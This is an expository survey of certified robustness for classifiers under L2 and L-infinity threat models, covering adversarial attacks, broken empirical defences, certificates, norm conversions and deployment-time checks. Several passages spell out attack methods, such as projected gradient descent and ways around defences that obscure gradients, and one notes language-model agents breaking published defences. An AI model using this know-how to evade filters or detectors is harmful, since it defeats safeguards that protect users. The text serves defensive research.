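# Certified robustness against L2- and L-infinity-bounded attacks: the standard threat model and why certified defences are judged by it

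## Adversarial examples and the move from testing to proof

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning that tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's prediction. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier receives the photograph as a vector x, with one number for each colour channel of each pixel. It computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. In an ordinarily trained network, a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice is often enough to give a wrong class the highest score. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

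For several years researchers tested defences by running known attacks against them and reporting how many test images the classifier still labelled correctly. Most of these defences failed once somebody designed a better attack. These failures are the main argument for wanting a proof of robustness.

### The first attacks

Two groups discovered the problem independently. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented at a conference in 2013) approached it from computer security. It describes an attack on a detector that identifies malicious PDF files by counting certain keywords in their structure. An attacker cannot easily delete objects from a PDF without corrupting it, but can add as many as they like. The attack therefore searches for the keyword additions that lower the file's malice score the most, up to a fixed number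 of additions. Against a linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean length for which x + r is a valid image that the network gives that label. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of photographs as ostriches, though it had classified the originals correctly. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, one small network misclassified every training image after tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on these images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them. Testing with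 random noise therefore provides very little information about the worst case.

Both attacks take place at prediction time, when training is over and the attacker can change only the input. Both also assume a white-box attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attacker with full access to the network's architecture and weights and to the defence, but not to the particular random numbers the defence will draw. A defence that survives such an attacker does not depend on keeping the model secret. Secrecy gave little protection when Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no access to the trained model. This attacker built a substitute from 100 sample files, using the target's own answers as labels, and succeeded only slightly less often than the attacker with full access.

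### How an attack searches

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear model. If the score is w·x, adding a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in magnitude, the most damaging perturbation moves every entry of x by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the matching weight. This shifts the score by εmn, where n is the number of entries and m is the average magnitude of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays tiny.

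A deep network is not linear, but near any given input its gradient serves the same role as w. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change increases the loss, which training reduces. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, δ = ε·sign(∇L(x, y)), where L is the loss and y the true label. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, this raised the error of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

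Stronger attacks repeat the step. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the usual procedure, projected gradient descent. For an L-infinity budget, which caps the change to each entry, it runs

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α·sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

The attack starts at a random point within the budget and takes a step of size α. It then clips any entry that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit, and computes a new gradient for the next step. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on how many the search needed to converge.

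Defenders can use the same search. In adversarial training, developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) formulates this as a min-max problem, in which training chooses the weights that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. For smooth functions, a classical theorem shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the weights. But nobody can be sure of having found the worst perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains that because the inner search is approximate, training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so the resulting model has no robustness guarantee.

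A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have got stuck even though an adversarial example exists within the budget. In the 2013 malware experiments by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers, but only because their scores were so flat over large regions that the gradient was close to zero and the search could make no progress. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, it escaped these regions.

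### A record of broken defences

Five years later, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on the same effect, now often built in by design, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. These defences left attackers without a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. Some inserted a step with no usable derivative, some randomised the computation, and others ran such a long chain of operations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

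Each obstacle had a workaround. Where a defence first "cleans" the image with a non-differentiable function whose output stays close to its input, the attacker runs that function as it stands but treats it as the identity when computing the gradient. Where a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Several results, with the accuracy that the designers had reported under their own strongest attacks:

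| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable ones before classification) | 46% | 9% |

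The second row is the most instructive, because adversarial training without the encoding did better than 30% at the same budget. The designers had trained their model against a weak attack, and it resisted only that attack. The designers of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack, over more random draws, as computationally impossible.

Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that obscured gradients and partly broke the other. The two papers that did not obscure gradients both used adversarial training, and their claims held. The method of Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when an attacker could change each colour channel of each pixel by up to 8 of its 256 levels. The study excluded two accepted papers with provable claims, so its results cover only uncertified defences.

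*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. By 2020 evaluation had improved, and nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen such defences from three leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended model. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general, but it does show that peer review and honest attempts by the designers to break their own defences were not enough to catch these weaknesses.

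Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated has weakened. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents try to break published defences unaided. One agent succeeded on 13% of the real-world defences, and another, with a stronger model, on 21%. These figures are for the models of March 2025. If attacks become easy to produce, a defence that seems robust only because nobody has found the right attack will be broken sooner.

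Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a given set of attacks, is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and each better attack can lower that bound.

### What a proof has to establish

Write F(x) for the class that the model predicts. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, use the standard definition: F is ε-locally robust at x if

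F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ is the chosen norm, usually L2 or L-infinity. The definition covers one input at a time, and the true label does not appear in it. A model that is confidently wrong at x can be locally robust there, and it then stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A model that returns "cat" for everything is locally robust everywhere.

A certificate is a proof that this condition holds at a particular x. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe the task as an optimisation problem, in which the quantity to minimise over all inputs within the budget is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. If the minimum is positive for every rival, no attack within the budget can succeed. An attack computes the difference at particular points, so it gives only an upper bound on the minimum. A certifier computes a provable lower bound. If that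 bound is positive for every rival, it rules out all attacks within the budget, including those not yet invented.

A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the prediction can change within the budget. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "not certified" is sound. Given enough time, a complete certifier either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. With an incomplete certifier, "not certified" may mean that an adversarial example exists or merely that the bound was too loose. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, and the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Some certifiers relax soundness by allowing a small probability of error, such as 0.1%.

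Brau and colleagues stress that a model can be robust without being certifiable. A model trained on heavily varied data may be very hard to fool, yet offer no way to prove it. Li and colleagues report this pattern for strong empirical defences. Complete verification can confirm that small models with these defences are highly robust, but most incomplete methods cannot.

A certificate can also be valid but cover almost nothing. Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can amplify a change in its input, and noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples. The bounds they found were large, with a product of about 793,000. Even with the normalisation layers left out, a top score that leads by 10 points would certify an L2 radius of only about 0.000009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, roughly four hundred times smaller than the smallest change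 an 8-bit image can record in a single channel.

### Three uses of certification

The word "certified" covers work at three stages of a model's life, which Mangal and colleagues separate.

In certified training, developers build the bound, or something close to it, into the loss so that the model learns weights that make proofs easy. The bound has to be differentiable and fast enough to compute over thousands of batches, which rules out most complete methods.

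Certification on a test set takes place after training and before deployment, when the evaluator knows the clean inputs and their labels. Certified accuracy is the share of these inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which its prediction provably stays the same under every perturbation within the budget. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound. Treating certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under attack also requires assuming that the correct label does not change within the budget.

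In deployment, the system runs the check on each input and returns a prediction only if the check passes. Otherwise it abstains or passes the case to a person. The check applies to the received input, which an attacker may already have altered, and it must run as fast as inputs arrive. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 verification competition in which leading methods needed as much as five minutes per input to finish on up to 80% of cases, on a small adversarially trained network. That delay is acceptable when evaluating a test set, but too long for processing camera images in a moving car. Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification is mainly useful for models trained to be certified, because fast, incomplete checks are sufficient for them.

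The proofs come from three families of methods. The first includes bound propagation, which works layer by layer to bound the scores the network can produce over all allowed inputs, and exact verification, which splits the problem into cases until it reaches a definite answer. The second uses Lipschitz networks, which have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change, so the gap between the top two scores determines a certified radius. The third, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and the size of the majority determines a radius that holds with high probability.

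## The allowed perturbations: L2 and L-infinity balls

A certificate covers only the inputs that the threat model allows the attacker to submit. Take a clean input x with d entries, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The standard set of allowed inputs is

S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1},

where ‖·‖ is the L2 or the L-infinity norm and ε is the budget. Mathematicians call the set of all δ with norm at most ε a ball, whatever its shape. Li and colleagues define the attacker to match: given x and its true label, the attacker may submit any point of the ball around x, and succeeds if the model gives it any other label. An attacker who needs one particular wrong label has a harder task, so a certificate against the general attacker covers this one too.

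The limit on pixel values matters most for very dark and very bright pixels, since a black pixel can only become lighter. The limit is easy to include with an L-infinity budget, because the allowed values of pixel i form an interval from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). An L2 ball cut off at the pixel limits has no such simple form. A certifier can ignore the limits and remain sound, because its proofs then cover a larger set than necessary, but it may fail to certify an input whose only adversarial examples have impossible pixel values.

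The attacker is white-box, so it may use the model's weights, as well as x and its label, to choose δ. The definition does not limit the attacker's computing time.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, consider a weaker attacker, who must add the same perturbation u to every input. They argue that this is often more realistic, because an attacker may be unable to compute a new perturbation for each input in real time. If L is the loss and E is the average over the data, standard robust training minimises E[max L(x + δ)], with a separate maximum for each input, whereas training against universal perturbations minimises max E[L(x + u)]. The second quantity can never exceed the first, because a shared perturbation can't raise the loss on any input above the maximum for that input. A standard certificate therefore also protects against universal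 perturbations, but it gives more protection than a system needs if those are the only threat. Xu and Singh's training method improved accuracy on unmodified inputs by up to 10.3% over standard certified training.

### The two shapes

For an input with two entries, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L2 ball is a circle. An L-infinity bound limits each entry separately, so changing one entry doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. Under an L2 bound it does, because the squared changes must add up to no more than ε². An attacker who changes k entries equally can change each by at most ε/√k.

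A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels each, so d = 3,072 entries. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one entry by 127 of its 255 steps, 100 entries by 12 steps each, or all entries by about 2.3 steps each. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every entry at once, but none by more than 8 steps. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels, an L2 budget of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 doesn't allow that, but it lets the attacker shift all 784 pixels by 0.3.

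Which ball is more dangerous depends on the model. For a linear model, let w be the predicted class's weights minus a rival class's weights, and let m be the gap between the two classes' scores. The smallest L-infinity perturbation that closes the gap has size m/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. The smallest L2 perturbation has size m/‖w‖₂. The most damaging L2 perturbation is proportional to w, so it mainly changes the entries with large weights, while the most damaging L-infinity perturbation changes every entry by the full ε.

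Suppose all 3,072 weights have the same magnitude a. Then an attacker needs an L-infinity change of m/(3,072a) or an L2 change of m/(55.4a) to close the gap. If the model instead relies on a single entry with weight a, both distances are m/a. For a fixed length of w, concentrating the weights on a few entries therefore increases the L-infinity change an attacker needs but doesn't affect the L2 change.

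### Converting one norm into the other

The largest squared entry of δ is one of the d terms in the sum of squares, and no other term exceeds it. Taking square roots gives

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The L2 and L-infinity norms are equal when δ changes a single entry, and their ratio reaches its maximum, √d, when δ changes every entry by the same amount. An L-infinity certificate of radius r therefore covers all perturbations with L2 norm up to r, and an L2 certificate of radius r covers all perturbations with L-infinity norm up to r/√d. Neither of these covered radii can be increased without knowing more about the model.

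For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can produce a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, so only an L2 certificate of at least 1.74 rules out every such attack. An L2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 2.3/255. Conversely, an L-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of 0.031, about one-sixteenth of an L2 budget of 0.5.

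The gap widens as images get larger. ImageNet photographs at the usual 224 by 224 pixels have 150,528 entries, so an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of about 0.66/255, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. The certificate still covers changes of 1/255 to any set of up to 65,025 entries, or 43% of the image. This dependence on dimension is one reason randomized smoothing does poorly against L-infinity-bounded attacks on large images.

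These conversions describe the worst case, but the typical case is not much better. A random point in the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image is at an L2 distance of about 1.0 from the image. An L2 certificate of 0.5 therefore misses nearly all of that ball, even though it allows a much larger change to any single pixel than the ball does.

### The customary budgets

Researchers report results at a few fixed budgets. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, use the following pairs, which they describe as common in the literature. The table adds the conversions. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images.

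| Dataset | L-infinity budget | L2 radius needed to cover it | L2 budget | L-infinity radius it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.2/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.43 | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.32/255 |

In every row, the L2 budget is larger than the L-infinity budget but smaller than √d times it. Neither ball therefore contains the other, so a certificate for one does not imply a certificate for the other.

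The denominator of 255 comes from 8-bit images, where 1/255 is one step of brightness. Researchers mostly take the numerators from earlier work. Jiang and colleagues took their values from certified-training papers of 2022 and 2023. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, chose theirs to agree with work from 2018 and 2019. The budget of 8/255 was already in use by 2018, when Athalye and colleagues tested adversarial training with it on CIFAR-10. Reusing a budget is useful because it makes new methods comparable with older ones, but it isn't evidence that real attackers stay within that budget. Researchers also dispute whether these balls match what people can see.

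L2 budgets have changed more over time than L-infinity budgets. Croce and Hein used L2 budgets of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, well below the values in the table, but their L-infinity budgets of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST are still in use. Their L2 budgets were probably smaller partly because of what their method could certify.

The pixel range sets a firm upper limit on the L-infinity budget. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. The balls around all images then contain this same grey image, so no classifier can be robust on two images with different labels. The larger MNIST budget, 0.3, is more than half of this limit.

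Most certification methods suit only one of the two norms. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, covers only L-infinity. Its methods rely on bound propagation, and the exact shape of an L2 ball is hard to track after a linear layer and a ReLU. To show the difference in scale, the benchmark cites an L2 evaluation on models with 192 hidden units, whereas its own network has more than 10 million parameters. Developers therefore often choose the norm for technical reasons that give an attacker no reason to choose the same one.

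### When the attacker uses a different norm

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the general rule as a theorem. Suppose a certificate covers an ℓp ball of radius r, where ℓp stands for L1, L2, L-infinity or any norm between them. An attacker who measures perturbations in the ℓq norm may find adversarial examples at any size above

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

The proof compares changing a single entry by t with changing all d entries by t. The first perturbation has size t in every norm, and the second has size t·d^(1/p) in the ℓp norm, where 1/p is zero for L-infinity. Setting p = 2 and q = ∞ gives a radius of r/√d, and swapping them gives r, as derived earlier.

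Beyond the threshold, adversarial examples are possible, but the theorem doesn't prove that any exist. Cullen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a change of norm can negate any certificate. But the guarantee still holds below the threshold, and whether that is enough depends on the dimension and the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate of 0.5 covers an L-infinity budget of 2/255, which requires a radius of only 0.43, but it is far too small for a budget of 8/255.

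*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that classify network traffic from a written description of its features. The attacker can change each feature it directly controls, such as the destination port or the sizes of outgoing packets, by up to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30 on a normalised scale, which is an L-infinity budget. The certificate comes from randomized smoothing with noise on the same features, but its radius is in L2.

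An L2 radius of 0.05 looks as if it matched the smallest budget, but it covers L-infinity changes of only 0.010 to 0.013. Covering a budget of 0.05 takes an L2 radius of 0.05·√k, where k is the number of features under the attacker's control. Li reports certified accuracy at both radii for two models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B:

| Dataset | Controllable features | L2 radius needed | Certified accuracy at 0.05 (LLaMA3 / Qwen3) | At the radius needed (LLaMA3 / Qwen3) |
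|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 76.2% / 67.5% | 69.4% / 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.250 | 81.7% / 100% | 65.0% / 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 (more noisy training copies) | 27 | 0.260 | 75.6% / 69.0% | 65.5% / 64.9% |

The right-hand column applies to the stated threat and is up to 17 percentage points lower. The loss is tolerable because the attacker controls so few features that √k is only between 3.7 and 5.2, compared with 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. Even so, no input could be certified against the attacker's next budget, 0.15, which requires a radius of at least 0.56. At the noise level used for these results, 200 noisy samples can certify a radius of at most about 0.46. Adding more noise raises this limit but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

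Li also reports how often the smoothed models withstood attacks with L-infinity budgets of 0.05 and 0.15, alongside their certified accuracy at L2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15. The models withstood the attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed, but Li warns that this does not show whether the certificates cover those attacks, because the same radius allows a different set of perturbations in each norm.

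### Certifying several norms at once

A defender who doesn't know which norm the attacker will use can try to certify the union of several balls, which is a much stronger requirement than certifying one. Croce and Hein attacked ordinarily trained networks under an L1 budget, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, and under an L-infinity budget. No adversarial example from either attack fell inside the other attack's ball.

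Their method certifies only the L1 and L-infinity norms and derives guarantees for the other norms by geometry. The union of an L1 ball of radius ε₁ and an L-infinity ball of radius ε∞ contains an L2 ball, but that ball is small in high dimension. With their CIFAR-10 budgets, ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, its radius is 0.037. A ReLU network allows a better bound because it is piecewise linear. Around x there is a region in which every class score is a linear function of the input, so the boundary between the predicted class and any other is flat. If the L1 and L-infinity balls both fit inside this region and lie on the same side of a flat boundary, so does every straight line between them. The guarantee therefore extends to the convex hull of the two balls, which these lines fill. The largest L2 ball in the hull has a radius of about √(ε₁ε∞), here 0.125, which is more than three times the earlier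 figure and no longer depends on the input dimension.

Croce and Hein turned this into a training penalty that pushes both the class boundaries and the edges of the linear regions away from each training point, in L1 and in L-infinity distance. On the first 1,000 test images, the resulting CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 35.4% against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations at once, with an L2 budget of 0.1. None of the other networks they tested exceeded 2%. On MNIST the figure was 79.2%. But accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to 53%, from 77% with ordinary training.

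Jiang and colleagues tackled larger budgets. They divide the errors under a union of two balls into two parts: inputs that fail under the harder norm, and inputs that withstand it but fail under the other. Training for one norm does nothing to reduce the second part. One of their methods computes a worst-case loss for each norm and trains on the larger of the two. It also adds a penalty that brings the bounds for the two norms closer together on inputs the network already certifies. To keep training precise, the method computes bounds for only a small box around an adversarial example, which makes the training loss unsound, so a separate verifier checks the finished network. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 1.0 for L1, were:

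| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| Both norms from the start | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 26.3% |
| L-infinity first, then fine-tuning on both | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 29.3% |

The zero in the second row is for a budget of 8/255. An L2 certificate of 0.5 also covers L-infinity changes of 2/255, so at that smaller budget the same network has a certified accuracy of at least 56.5%.

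Training for both norms removes most of the mismatch, but the fine-tuned network's clean accuracy is more than 11 percentage points lower than with training for L-infinity alone, and its L2 certified accuracy is just over half that of a network trained for L2 alone. On MNIST, joint training raised certified accuracy against all three norms from 38.5% to 70.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.0%.

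## What the defender sees: only the received input

The budget limits how far an attacker can move an input from its clean value x, but a deployed defender has no separate copy of x. The attacker chooses a perturbation δ and adds it before the model runs, so the defender receives only an input z, which is x + δ after an attack and x otherwise. The defender also has no true label to check the model's answer against.

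Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe three systems that see only the received input z. A driving system classifies camera frames, and somebody may have put a sticker on the sign in view. An online platform screens uploads, and a sender may have altered a forbidden image just enough to pass the filter. A face-recognition gate examines a person who may be trying to pass as someone else. A defender who had the clean input could classify it instead of z and would need no defence. Searching for the clean input doesn't help, because it could be any point in the ball around z, including z itself if nobody has attacked.

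### What extra evidence would change

A defender might also keep a log of past queries, which could expose attackers who lack the model's weights and search for an adversarial example by submitting many similar inputs. But a white-box attacker can run the whole search on a private copy of the model and submit one finished input, so the log contains nothing unusual. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) lists queries among the attacker's advantages, since an attacker can learn about the model by querying it, while the defender learns nothing comparable about the attacker.

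A second sensor can help more, depending on what the attacker can alter. Suppose a car photographs a road sign with two cameras. If the attacker can alter only one of the images, and the defender knows which, the defender can classify the other. If the attacker can alter each image by up to ε, the pair is a single received input with twice as many entries. The L-infinity budget for the pair is still ε, but the L2 budget rises to √2·ε because the squared lengths add. A sticker on the sign appears in both photographs. The threat model therefore has to state which sensors' readings the attacker cannot alter, and a defence that relies on a second sensor depends on that assumption being true.

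### A certificate at the received input covers the clean one

Mangal and colleagues prove that the deployment check protects the answer even though it runs on z. Suppose a sound certifier proves that F is ε-locally robust at an input z that an attacker made from x. Then:

1. The attacker stayed within the budget, so ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.
2. A norm gives the same distance in both directions, so x lies within ε of z.
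3. The certificate proves that F makes the same prediction everywhere within ε of z.
4. Therefore F(x) = F(z).

The system gives the same answer the model would have given without the attack. The defender doesn't need to find the original input x, because the certificate covers every input that x could be. This is true whether or not the attacker knew about the check. The argument also holds when pixel values are limited, since x and the received input z are both valid images.

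In a benchmark, the evaluator instead centres the certificate on the clean test input x and concludes that F would give the same label to every z in the ball. This conclusion applies to a classifier that always answers, and extending it to new inputs requires statistics. In deployment, the defender checks a single answer and can do so without knowing the correct label.

### Attacks that do not work in reverse

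Step 2 holds because adding −δ undoes the effect of adding δ, and the two have the same size. Many attacks outside the norm balls lack this symmetry. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the general rule. If B(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can make from x, the defender must certify the inverse set,

B⁻¹(z) = {x : z ∈ B(x)},

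which contains every clean input that could have led to z. For a norm ball of fixed radius, this is the same ball around z. If an attacker can only insert words into a text, the original is what remains after removing them, so the defender must certify against deletions. Against an attacker who can only delete words, the defender must certify against insertions.

The two sets can differ enormously in size. An attacker who may insert up to two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 into a ten-word message can produce more than 100 billion texts. A defender who receives twelve words has to consider at most 79 originals: the message as it stands, 12 versions with one word removed and 66 with two removed. The defender could run the model on all of them. A benchmark that required certification against insertions around clean messages would be far harder than the problem this defender faces. The malware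 detector that Biggio and colleagues attacked has the same asymmetry, because their attacker could add keywords to a PDF but not remove them.

A budget that depends on the input also breaks the symmetry between the original input x and the received input z. If an attacker may change x by up to 5% of its length, the change can be as much as 5.3% of the length of z, so the check has to use 5.3%.

### How much of the radius an attack can use up

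A clean input may pass the check while some attacked versions of it fail, because an attack can move the input closer to a class boundary. The loss has a limit. Let r(x) be the exact radius at x, meaning the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and suppose it is larger than ε, so that the attack can't change the prediction. Any differently classified input y is at least r(x) away from x, and z is at most ε away from x. By the triangle inequality,

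‖y − z‖ ≥ ‖y − x‖ − ‖z − x‖ ≥ r(x) − ε.

An attack of size ε therefore shrinks the radius by at most ε. The check requires a radius of ε at z, so a radius of 2ε at the clean input ensures that every attacked version passes (leaving aside exact ties).

Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant shrink at the same rate. Let q(z) be the margin and L the Lipschitz constant for the L2 norm. Zhang and colleagues use the standard certificate, r(z) = q(z)/(√2·L). An attack of size ε can lower the margin by at most √2·L·ε, which lowers the radius by at most ε. They also prove that a successful attack must leave a small margin on the wrong class, namely

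q(z) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x).

The defender doesn't know the margin q(x), only that it can't be negative. Setting q(x) = 0 in the inequality gives a rule to refuse any input z with q(z) ≤ √2·L·ε, which is the same as the ordinary certificate check.

If ε = 0.5 and the clean radius is 0.8, no attack can change the prediction, but an attack of size 0.5 can reduce the radius to 0.3. The check then fails and the system abstains, even though the prediction hasn't changed. An attacker can cause this by moving the input just over 0.3 towards the boundary. If the clean radius is instead 1.0, at least 0.5 remains after any attack, so the system always answers.

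A benchmark at budget 0.5 counts both of these inputs as certified. The difference shows up in results from Zargarbashi and colleagues, who applied randomized smoothing to ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Smoothing radii also shrink by at most ε, apart from sampling error. With a budget of 0.25, the standard score is the certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25, which was 53.6%. A system with a check would be sure to answer correctly under attack on only 47.6% of images, the certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

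Other certifiers do not guarantee this. If a certifier computes a loose bound, the bound may be looser at z than at x, so the check can fail on z even when the clean input x has a certified radius well above 2ε.

### A smaller check and the link to detection

A check of radius ε/2 gives a weaker guarantee that is sometimes enough. If two inputs x and z both pass this check and are at most ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each, so the model must make the same prediction at all three points. Therefore, for every pair of inputs at most ε apart, the predictions agree or the system abstains on at least one of them. Leino and colleagues defined this property in 2021 and called it global robustness, and Cullen and colleagues restate it in this form.

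The smaller check protects only clean inputs that would pass it themselves. If ε = 0.5 and a clean input is 0.1 from the boundary, an attacker can push it up to 0.4 past the boundary, where it passes a check of radius 0.25 with the wrong class. It would fail a check of radius 0.5.

The same factor of two appears in a result on detectors, which try to recognise attacked inputs and reject them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector for attacks of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is similarly robust to attacks of size ε/2. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier than classifying attacked inputs correctly. Given z, the classifier searches the ball of radius ε/2 around it for any input that the detector accepts, and returns the model's prediction there. The search must succeed, because the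 clean input is in the ball and the detector accepts it. By the triangle inequality, any input the search finds is within ε of the clean input, and at that distance the detector accepts only correctly classified inputs.

The search is far too slow for practical use, but the reduction is useful for checking whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors that had no robustness proofs. For 12 of them, the claimed detection rates implied a classifier, however slow, that was far more robust than any known one. Those rates are therefore more likely to come from testing against weak attacks than from real progress.

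Some certified detectors give a guarantee only if the clean input would also pass their check. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) covers models that label every pixel and attackers who replace a small rectangle of the image. The system hides a strip of the image, fills the gap with an image-reconstruction model and labels the result. It repeats this at enough positions that at least one strip must hide the whole patch. A pixel passes if it gets the same label every time, including when nothing is hidden. If a pixel passes on both the clean and the attacked image, both labels match the one computed with the patch hidden, so the attack didn't change the pixel's label. The proof doesn't apply if the pixel would have failed on the clean image, and a deployed defender can't tell whether it would have. The method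 certified 63% of pixels for patches covering 1% of the image, but only an evaluator with clean images can measure that share.

### Abstentions that an attacker can force

The check prevents wrong answers by withholding some answers. Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check carries no guarantee and that an adversary can trigger failures to make the model less useful. Any clean input with a radius between ε and 2ε is a potential target. In the ImageNet results above, 64.9% of images had a certified radius of at least 0.25, whether or not the prediction was correct, and 54.7% had at least 0.5. A system that checks for a radius of 0.25 therefore abstains on 35% of clean images, and an attacker who can perturb inputs by up to 0.25 may be able to raise this to 45%.

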